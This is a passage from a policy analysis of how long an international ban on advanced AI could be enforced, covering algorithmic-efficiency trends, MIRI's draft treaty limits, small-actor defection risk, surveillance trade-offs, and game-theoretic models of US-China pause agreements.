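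A more direct approach is to estimate how much compute past discoveries needed. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half would also have been possible on eight H100 chips. The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 such chips outside monitored facilities.

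The Transformer was one of the cheap discoveries. Its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. That much computing would cost less than $100 at autumn 2026 rental prices.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and everything companies kept secret. They also suggest that research increasingly needs more compute. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in this group would need 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, the level at which the draft treaty forbids training. But researchers with few chips would waste less compute and look for methods that need little of it. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

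Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reached a similar conclusion by separating methods that help at any scale from those that help mainly in large runs. In tests on small language models, the best combination of scale-independent methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Scale-dependent methods made the smallest models worse and performed about as well as the baseline in the larger ones. The researchers expect hardware limits to slow progress without stopping it, and to most affect scale-dependent advances, which often bring the largest improvements.

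A ban on large runs could slow progress more than Barnett's count implies, because small tests can miss methods that help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues argue that regulatory limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. They estimate that methods that help equally at every scale contributed only a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 9% a year. If all the progress they could not explain also came from such methods, the rate would be only about 29% a year. Both figures exclude any new invention as significant as the Transformer, and people might still make and recognise such an invention under a ban.

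### The case for restricting research

Limits on training still allow some progress, so Scher and colleagues argue that a ban must also cover research. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea but give three reasons to do it in this case.

If efficiency keeps tripling every year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored must shrink by two-thirds each year, so a limit of 16 chips would drop to a single chip in about two and a half years. After that, inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong even if it were possible.

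Progress also sometimes jumps. One estimate is that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain much higher, at 20- to 50-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017. A jump could make a threshold useless with little warning, leaving regulators less time to lower it than a steady decline would.

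Their last reason is that someone might find a different way to build AI that needs far less compute than deep learning, the training of large neural networks. A treaty built around large clusters of chips would then have little to monitor. As evidence that much better methods exist, they point out that people learn from far less data than current AI systems do. This suggests that such methods are possible, but not that anyone is close to finding them.

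Barnett judges in his 2026 paper that governments would probably need some research limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also co-wrote the draft treaty, so this is not an independent endorsement. But the argument needs only modest assumptions. Governments can scrap chips and raise the price of computation, but they can hardly make people forget a published method. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of hardware as merely difficult.

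### Whether research can be suppressed

This work would be easier to suppress because few people do it today. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a core group in the hundreds is critical to the most advanced models. The treaty's inspectors would interview such people, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so ending the funding and publication of forbidden work could stop much of it without many prosecutions. Barnett adds that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret programme without anyone noticing their absence.

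The wider group of people who know about AI is much harder to track. By the same estimates, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or even tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The draft would still permit research on medical diagnosis, robotics and other specific applications, and that work would keep training people in much of the same mathematics and software. A long ban might erode the practical knowledge needed for enormous training runs, but general knowledge of machine learning would remain.

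New training methods are also harder to detect than large data centres, which stand out by their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues concede that a small project on an alternative approach might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. States could run secret projects as well, and Barnett notes that those unwilling to let inspectors into military data centres may be equally unwilling to open classified research programmes. Without inspections, even a state that was keeping the ban would struggle to prove it.

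AI systems could eventually do the research themselves. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up progress towards superintelligence much, but that judgement is becoming outdated. The 2026 evidence review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds that the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough for progress to feed on itself, but that newer systems are probably getting close. This feedback loop requires better AI to add research capacity faster than new discoveries become harder to make. The review cites estimates, based on limited data, that this condition would hold in three subfields if AI did all the work.

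Under a ban, these systems would have to work with whatever compute they could get. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists several possible bottlenecks, including compute for experiments, compute for running the AI researchers, and human labour for tasks AI cannot yet do. The AI Futures modellers estimate that a hundredfold increase in coding labour roughly doubles research effort, and that no amount of extra coding labour could raise research effort more than 15-fold. AI researchers would therefore be much less useful without chips to test their ideas on. They could still weaken a ban considerably, because interviews and employment records would not reveal research done by a program.

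The timing of the ban is crucial. Barnett says that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while a few GPUs are enough to run one. If the ban starts before AI systems can do AI research, inspectors can concentrate on large-scale training and on people. If it starts later, they must also control what existing models do on small clusters, and they can't confirm that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. Each year of delay therefore makes a low *a* harder to achieve.

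### What slower progress does to the cost

The cost formula gives a rough idea of how much time a ban could gain. The table compares the trend of the boom years with four slower ones. All the rates are illustrative, not forecasts.

| Case | *h* | *a* | Years for $1 billion to become $1 million | Years for $1 trillion to become $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 1.4 | 3 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Ban on large training runs | 1.15 | 1.2 | 21 | 43 |
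| Ban on large runs and chip progress | 1.05 | 1.2 | 30 | 60 |
| Ban on large runs and research | 1.15 | 1.02 | 43 | 87 |
| Ban on all three | 1.05 | 1.02 | about 100 | about 200 |

For a ban that covers only large training runs, 21 years may be too high an estimate for the thousandfold fall in cost. An *a* of 1.2 corresponds to a hundredfold cut in experiment compute on the AI Futures estimate. If experiment compute were cut only tenfold, the same fall in cost would take about 12 years. However, the cost of a forbidden system could fall more slowly than the table suggests, because better algorithms may do more for existing capabilities than for new ones. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, comes with the same caveat.

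A ban on large training runs alone would therefore not stop the cost of advanced AI from falling. It could delay the fall by a decade or two, which might be enough for a halt that ends when researchers solve a particular problem. But a permanent ban would still become cheaper and cheaper to violate within the lifetime of the people who signed it.

Governments would have to cut experiments by a factor of about 24,000 to lower *a* to 1.02 through less compute alone, if the AI Futures estimate held that far. In practice, they would have to suppress the research itself. If they succeeded and also nearly froze chip progress, they could postpone cheap superintelligence for generations. Silicon might even reach its physical limits before superintelligence became cheap, since an *h* of 1.05 compounds to about a 130-fold improvement over the century, and chips have already used part of the 200-fold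 efficiency gain that physics seemed to allow in 2023.

A technical breakthrough or a lapse in enforcement could greatly speed up such a slow decline. On the slowest path, a single 7.2-fold jump, the estimate for the Transformer that Scher and colleagues cite, would cut the cost as much as 29 years of steady decline, and a 50-fold jump would cut it as much as 57 years. If the restrictions lapsed for one year and progress returned to its old rate, costs would fall as much in that year as in 21 years under the ban. Restrictions on chips and research can therefore keep the cost high for a century only if governments enforce them almost without a break.

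## When small actors could defect, and what enforcement would then require

As forbidden AI gets cheaper to build, inspectors have to look for smaller and smaller projects. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues specifies what inspectors would look for, and its numbers allow a rough estimate of how long the search would stay manageable.

### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

The draft forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it in advance, disclose the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Such runs could use only methods on an approved list, so a new technique would be a sign of forbidden research. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

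A separate rule in the draft forbids anyone to train an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP. It limits further training rather than use because governments cannot stop people from using copies of models that are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and they have published the weights of many (the numerical settings a computer needs to run a copy).

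To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would track new AI chips from the factory to the facilities that use them. Owners could keep their chips and continue running today's AI services, though some owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

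Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s as a compromise. On optimistic assumptions, that many chips take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a forbidden run on an unmonitored cluster would be impractically slow. The chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. They think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

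To find small sites, governments would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, and informants. Member countries would protect informants from retaliation and offer them asylum. If credible evidence pointed to a hidden site, the treaty's governing council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. The draft allows 20 such inspections per country each year. That may be enough to check a handful of suspected data centres, but far too few if thousands of small sites could be dangerous.

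### How quickly fixed limits lose their force

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes an unmonitored 16-chip cluster two years to reach today will take the same cluster eight months if it starts a year from now. If it starts in two years, it will take less than three months, and in three years, less than one. To keep the time at two years, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall to a single chip within about two and a half years.

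Large projects would shrink just as fast. One that needs 10,000 chips now would need only 100 after 4.2 years, and would then be about as hard to find as the smallest sites that worry Scher and colleagues. If a ban limited efficiency gains to 1.2-fold a year, the same reduction would take 25 years.

The draft lets regulators adjust its thresholds. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. The body would also test models from approved training runs to learn how capable a model a given amount of training now produces. Regulators could keep the rules up to date as long as progress was gradual. But each time they lowered the limit on chips, more people would own regulated equipment, and inspectors would have more work.

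Eventually the limit would reach home computers. As an illustration, take a consumer processor that can sustain 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly what a high-end gaming card manages. In a year of continuous work it performs

10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

If a capability needs *C* FLOP with today's methods, a year on one such processor will be enough after

*t* = ln(*C* ÷ 3.15 × 10²¹) ÷ ln(*g*) years

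where *g* is the combined yearly gain from better algorithms and better processors. If only algorithms improve, a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today comes within reach in about 5 years at threefold gains, or 32 years at 1.2-fold gains. One that needs 10²⁸ FLOP takes about 14 or 82 years. The table adds an intermediate target and some of the illustrative rates used earlier for different kinds of ban.

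| Yearly gain in algorithms and hardware | Years if 10²⁴ FLOP needed today | Years if 10²⁶ | Years if 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and none | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 1.2 and none | 32 | 57 | 82 |
| 3 and 1.4 (no ban) | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 1.2 and 1.15 (ban on large runs) | 18 | 32 | 46 |
| 1.02 and 1.05 (ban on large runs, research and chip progress) | 84 | 151 | 218 |

Small companies would reach a given capability before individuals. A permitted 16-chip cluster does about 160 times as much work as the processor in this example. If hardware stays the same, a company with that cluster would get the capability about 4.6 years earlier if algorithms improve threefold a year, and about 28 years earlier if they improve 1.2-fold a year.

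The formula includes only speed. A real model must also fit in the computer's memory, and its developer needs data and skill. Small runs may also benefit less from better algorithms, as Gundlach and colleagues found. These obstacles would make the true times longer, although someone could shorten those times by linking several processors or starting from a published model.

The greatest uncertainty is in *C*. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system or can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they set the limit low. Past models give only a rough lower bound. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and did not produce superintelligence, so superintelligence would have needed more with 2023 methods, if those methods could have produced it at all.

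This uncertainty matters much more if a ban slows progress. Every extra factor of 100 in *C* adds 4.2 years at threefold annual gains, but 25 years at 1.2-fold gains. Under an effective ban, if the guess about the dangerous level is wrong, home computers could therefore become a problem generations earlier or later than expected.

### Why the number of capable actors matters

Suppose that each actor able to build forbidden AI has a 0.1% chance of defecting in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that none of *n* actors defects in 50 years is 0.999 raised to the power 50*n*, which is 61% for 10 actors and under 1% for 100. If the number of actors starts at 10 and grows by 5% a year, passing 100 near the end, the chance is about 12%.

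Real actors do not decide independently, however. Suppose a worldwide taboo against superintelligence has an even chance of taking hold. If it does, nobody defects; if it doesn't, each actor has a 0.2% chance of defecting each year. The average risk per actor is still 0.1% a year, but 100 actors now have about a 50% chance of going 50 years without a defection. Whether the taboo takes hold then matters far more than how many actors there are. But a shared belief can also fail everywhere at once, for instance if a respected laboratory claimed to have made superintelligence safe.

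Not every defection would succeed. If the authorities stopped nine attempts in ten, 100 capable actors would be no more dangerous than 10 facing no enforcement. Some attempts would also fail without intervention, because training an advanced model is difficult.

Enforcement would have to be much better if people could build advanced AI on home computers. If ten million people owned adequate hardware and only one in a million of them tried each year, there would be 500 attempts in 50 years. For a 61% chance that none succeeded, 999 in 1,000 attempts would have to fail.

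In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines this problem for technology in general. He hypothesises that at some level of technological development, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are now. This could happen if, for example, mass destruction became so easy that a few individuals could cause it. He assumes that a small number of people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He thinks halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would require one such person or thousands.

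A critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is a good reason to expect fewer attempts with a weapon that has no other use, but it is less reassuring about AI, because someone who builds a forbidden system may expect it to make them rich, cure a disease or protect their country.

Bostrom treats dangers of this kind separately, as cases where people with ordinary motives have reasons to take a terrible risk. He imagines that the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1% chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. They might still have tested it, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Similarly, a ban on AI has to restrain people who think the danger is exaggerated or think they can manage it, as well as the few who want destruction. Persuasion could therefore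 help a ban on AI more than a ban on a pure weapon, since people can change their minds about whether a system is safe.

### Whether stronger actors could defend against weaker ones

The main reason to worry less about small actors is that large ones usually get new capabilities first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect lets everyone achieve more with the same budget, including those who spend the most.

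In one illustration, a large investor is the first to reach a new capability as training gets cheaper. A medium-sized company reaches it later, and eventually an individual does too. By then, the large investor has moved on to something better. If the capability is dangerous, the delay gives society time to prepare. The leading developer can test its model, warn the government, and use its more advanced systems to find and fix software weaknesses before a less capable attacker exploits them. Governments can also tighten controls on other things an attacker would need, such as laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA.

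This protection has gaps even without a ban. Small specialised models can also be dangerous. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and that similar tools could help design biological weapons. The consumer processor in the earlier example could do that much computation in under twelve days. Some technologies also favour the attacker so strongly that a better model is little help to the defender. For example, a good protein-prediction system may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one helped design.

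A ban would remove much of the protection that comes from large developers being ahead. Pilz and colleagues argue that large developers lose their lead when they approach a ceiling on performance, because further gains in efficiency bring them little while others keep catching up. Their examples include reading handwritten digits, which programs could already do with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. A ban would create a similar ceiling by law, but only for those who obeyed it. The first actor to exceed that ceiling would therefore be a defector. No law-abiding developer would have studied the new capability, and nobody would have a stronger system to use against it.

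Pilz and colleagues expect a pause to work only while few actors have access to the dangerous capability. During a longer pause, the access effect would give more actors that capability, and stopping them might require global coordination and strict oversight of computing. They warn that even these measures might not give full control.

How much a halt gives up depends on which threat comes next. An early warning and a better defensive model could be very valuable against AI that helps criminals break into computers, but they might be worth nothing against superintelligence, since a developer who cannot control its own system can hardly rely on it for defence. Scher and colleagues consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. Anyone who agrees will see little loss in giving up the chance to encounter superintelligence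 early. The objection is strongest for capabilities between the frozen frontier and superintelligence, which a ban would also forbid.

Law-abiding actors would still have far more computing power than defectors. Running a model takes computing power, as training does, so the amount available limits how many copies can work at once. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers near a ceiling could use this advantage to run more defensive systems than an attacker could match. A coalition that kept its data centres could do the same during a halt.

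But even modest hardware could run many copies of a model. By a common rule of thumb, a language model uses about three times as much computation for each token in training as it does to generate one. A machine that spent a year training a model on 100 billion tokens could then generate up to 300 billion a year, or nearly 10,000 every second. The real figure would be lower, because processors usually work less efficiently when generating text, but it could still be enough for many copies to work at the same time. A coalition could run vastly more copies, but they would be of weaker models. Its greater numbers might make up for that, depending on how far ahead the defector's model was.

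The defector could also publish the model's weights. Pilz and colleagues describe such a release as immediate and irreversible, because the developer loses all control over who runs the model. Inspectors who seized the original computer a day later could not recover the copies. A ban could survive many failed attempts to defect, but one successful defection followed by a release would let people use a model they could never have trained themselves. Enforcers would therefore have to act before the weights spread, which may be long before anyone uses them to do harm.

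### Enforcement against states outside the treaty

Small actors could also work from a country that had not joined the ban, and some of these countries might start projects of their own. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next most advanced developer would probably catch up with them in a couple of years, though nobody knows how long it would then take to reach superintelligence.

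The draft tries to make staying outside unattractive. Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need permission to sell non-members other advanced chips. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries under monitoring, but the coalition could withdraw that access too. Members could own AI chips and use them for permitted purposes.

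Taiwan would need a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips but has an unusual diplomatic status. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts international inspections of its nuclear facilities without belonging to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

If a state pursued superintelligence anyway, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft permits "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Members would agree not to treat these as aggression or to retaliate. A state could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards.

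A non-member, however, would not have promised to refrain from retaliation. That risk may be tolerable if the target is a weak state with one illegal data centre, but much less so if it is a nuclear-armed rival.

Cheaper training would also weaken these tools. An embargo on AI chips works while a dangerous project needs thousands of them, but it achieves little if ordinary computers already in the country are enough. Bombs can destroy a large data centre, but they are not a sensible response to a program running on office computers in a city. In that case, the coalition would depend on the local government to police its own population. Bostrom compares a state that refuses to a failed state that shelters pirates. He argues that other countries would have good grounds for complaint even if the state refused because it valued its citizens' privacy. Preventing dangerous acts by individuals can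 therefore require strong global governance as well as strong policing at home.

### Limiting progress or watching ordinary computers

Governments have two main ways to make a ban outlast the spread of capable hardware. They can try to keep forbidden AI from becoming cheap enough for small actors to build, which is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as large training runs. Otherwise, they have to monitor ordinary computers. If they do neither, the ban will depend on everyone who can build forbidden AI choosing not to.

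Bostrom describes what an extreme version of the second course could involve. He defines preventive policing as the ability to stop almost any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act, including people whom no punishment would deter. In his example, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can send a police unit or a drone. He calculates that if the system cost $140 per person each year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global output.

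Bostrom does not recommend building this kind of surveillance. It could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow an alternative. He declines to judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and points out the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance.

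Inspectors looking for forbidden AI would need to monitor powerful processors rather than people, and manufacturers could build some of the necessary checks into new chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand covert tampering by capable states. That estimate is for AI chips, which are far less numerous than home computers and easier to inspect. Older computers would lack these checks for as long as they kept working. And because training can look much like other heavy computation, a reliable check might have to reveal a lot about what an owner was doing in private.

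Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor home computers, so their treaty relies on research restrictions to keep the cost of developing advanced AI high enough that such monitoring is unnecessary. If the restrictions failed, the coalition would have to monitor home computers anyway or accept that it could no longer enforce the ban.

Bostrom's analysis gives some support to that bet. He thinks it can make sense to avoid particularly dangerous lines of research, though he calls giving up technological progress in general "exceedingly unpromising" because it is unrealistic and would itself amount to permanent stagnation. One of his examples of dangerous research is using lasers to enrich uranium, which could let a country make bomb material with less energy and a smaller plant. Research that makes advanced AI trainable on a few chips would remove a similar barrier. But he regards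 censorship as a stopgap at best. Even if governments suppress an idea, someone else may discover it independently.

Critics of MIRI's treaty fear that it would enable authoritarian rule even without inspections of home computers. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse some of its powers, such as controlling centralised chips and tracking researchers. They reply that building superintelligence carries a much greater risk of the same kind. If a company built a superintelligence that followed orders, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with few checks on how they used it. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports and conduct extensive surveillance. To limit abuse, they suggest narrowly defined powers, control by several countries and more transparency.

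The reply is fairly strong for the treaty as drafted. Inspecting data centres and tracking thousands or tens of thousands of researchers would be a serious intrusion, but most people would never meet an inspector. The reply is weaker if the ban has to cover computers in people's homes, because of the surveillance needed to enforce it. A government that could watch every computer, and that controlled the most capable AI still permitted, would already have much of the power that the treaty is supposed to prevent anyone from having.

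The monitoring could stop when a conditional halt like MIRI's ended, but under permanent relinquishment every later government would inherit the monitoring system and the temptation to misuse it.

Governments also could not safely wait for research restrictions to fail before deciding whether to monitor home computers. Bostrom expects a reliable system of mass surveillance would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. He considers building such a system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but admits that its existence could make oppression more likely. A coalition that wanted this monitoring as a fallback would therefore have to start building it while its restrictions still seemed to be working, when the public would have the least reason to accept it.

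## Whether rival states would keep the agreement as compute grows

A coalition that could stop every small project would still depend on the governments leading it. The United States and China would be the hardest members to police, because each could run a large secret project and resist punishment if the other found it. The AI Futures Project's Plan A describes how two governments that distrust each other might keep such an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long they would want to keep it.

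### The terms of Plan A

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Inspectors then look for existing chips, most of which are in data centres too large to hide, and use sales records to find the rest. Nearly all the chips end up in licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each country's auditors can see what the other is doing. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop.

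The plan estimates that 98.5% of existing chips would be found. It assumes that a rival would hide the other 1.5% and train military AI on them, and calculates that the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog disputed the scenario's claim that a covert project would not be worth attempting because its chance of victory is below 10%. The commenter argued that China would gain from a covert project whatever its outcome, because the agreement would slow the United States. That benefit is a reason for China to sign the agreement, but China would get it without cheating.

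AI development continues under the plan. Both governments raise a shared limit on capability at the same pace until AI matches the best human experts in the mid-2030s, then pause until about 2040 while those systems work on alignment. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) note in their write-up of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

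The stock of chips also keeps growing. Kokotajlo warns in the interview that if the deal broke down, the two countries might race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. The plan therefore lets each side destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal. Each side would control kill switches for the other's new data centres, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China.

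Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that making data centres vulnerable does not necessarily make an agreement stable. A government that feared losing its chips might, for example, strike first. Friedman also complains that the plan treats Mongolia and Canada, which would host the Chinese data centres, as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan details how to watch and destroy chips but contains no procedures for making decisions. Without them, a dispute over when to raise the limit could end the agreement even if nobody had cheated.

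### What each side gains by cheating

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a leading country and a follower that have agreed to pause. At a review date, each decides whether to keep pausing or to advance in secret. The table gives the payoff to the country making the choice.

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Advance** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

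These payoffs are based on the assumption that surviving is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally if both pause or both develop AI. The chance of catastrophe is assumed to be 10% if both pause, 20% if only one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, and 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 if it develops AI while its rival pauses.

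Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both held back.

Monitoring makes cheating less attractive. If inspectors discover a secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is credible because the victim gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting. Let *m* be the rate at which inspectors would discover a cheater, in findings per month, and *w* the response window in months. The cheater escapes discovery with probability e^(−*mw*), so cheating does not pay as long as

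3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

or, rearranged, *m* ≥ 0.383 ÷ *w*. With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.032, which gives inspectors a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. In the model, that is enough to make a rational government comply. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

Inspections also cost something, which Gan sets at 27 × *m* for each country. Since a mutual pause pays 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings a month. The least monitoring that deters cheating equals the most that both will pay for when

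*w* = 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

If the response window is any shorter, inspections good enough to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth.

### Why the response window shrinks

The follower in Gan's main example is six months behind the leader but would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. It makes progress partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, which at first provides 81% of its progress. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn. If the follower's own research moves at a constant speed *a*, and learning closes a share *δ* of the gap *G* each month, it catches up in

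*T* = ln(1 + *δG* ÷ *a*) ÷ *δ* months

In a mutual pause, *G* stays the same, but *a* would rise in any secret programme as the country gained more chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that doubling research speed takes four times as much compute, so the follower's own research would double in speed each year. If the leader can restart immediately, its response window equals the follower's catch-up time.

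| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Cost of the monitoring needed | Payoff from pausing, after that cost | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

Catch-up time falls to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections, even though neither has cheated and the visible gap between them has not changed. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, far longer than 18.9 months.

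An inspection rule that is adequate at the start of the pause can also become useless later. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret programme can stop one that began on the first day before it catches up, but not one that began a year into the pause, when catching up takes 8.61 months.

The date depends heavily on the assumptions, as Gan's other results illustrate.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
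|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |

Unlike the other figures, the 31.8 months results from the pause's scheduled end. Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and a country that began cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the restart.

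Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. In Gan's simulation of AI development, it lowers the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, or by about a third. Cutting the 10% risk used in the game by the same proportion raises the payoff from pausing to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and inspections more worthwhile, so the countries can manage with a response window of 5.44 months.

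Cheaper inspections can only delay the end of the agreement. As the follower's own research comes to drive most of its progress, the time it needs to catch up eventually halves every year. Suppose inspections cost nothing and detected cheating immediately, but the leader needed a month to restart. On a rough extension of Gan's calculation, after about five years the follower could catch up within that month. Five years might be long enough for Plan A, but not for a permanent ban.

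### Rivals of nearly equal strength

In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is equivalent to having only 1.7% of the leader's compute. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original cost, the agreement would never start. It could start at half the cost, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

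If the two countries are equally capable, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, so how long the agreement lasts depends on how large a lead the cheater needs for a decisive advantage. The agreement lasts until month 12.4 if the cheater needs the progress that a country racing at full speed would make in 12 months, and until month 22.8 if it needs 18 months' worth. If six months' worth is enough, the agreement never starts.

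How long the agreement lasts also depends on the share of control the leader expects from a race. In Gan's main example, each side expects half. If the leader expected 55%, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat, and the agreement would end at month 10.8. If the follower expected 55%, the agreement would last until month 25.7.

Finke assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, close to the gap in Gan's main example. Plan A would narrow that gap. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo says he wants other companies and countries to catch up with the leaders, so that no small group controls the most capable AI. He also wants developers to publish almost everything about how they train their models. This would make cheating easier to detect but would also help a follower learn from the leader. Gan finds that halving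 the rate of this learning lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Plan A's measures to prevent a monopoly could therefore leave each country less time to respond to cheating.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs to illustrate the argument and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. Gan also invented the cost of monitoring, and it is high: from the first day, the cheapest adequate inspections use up 57% of what each country gains by cooperating. Plan A estimates that the initial verification hardware would cost only a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. If that is right, the agreement could last much longer than 18.9 months. But neither estimate includes the danger that inspections would reveal military secrets, which Gan notes is one explanation for why arms control is rare.

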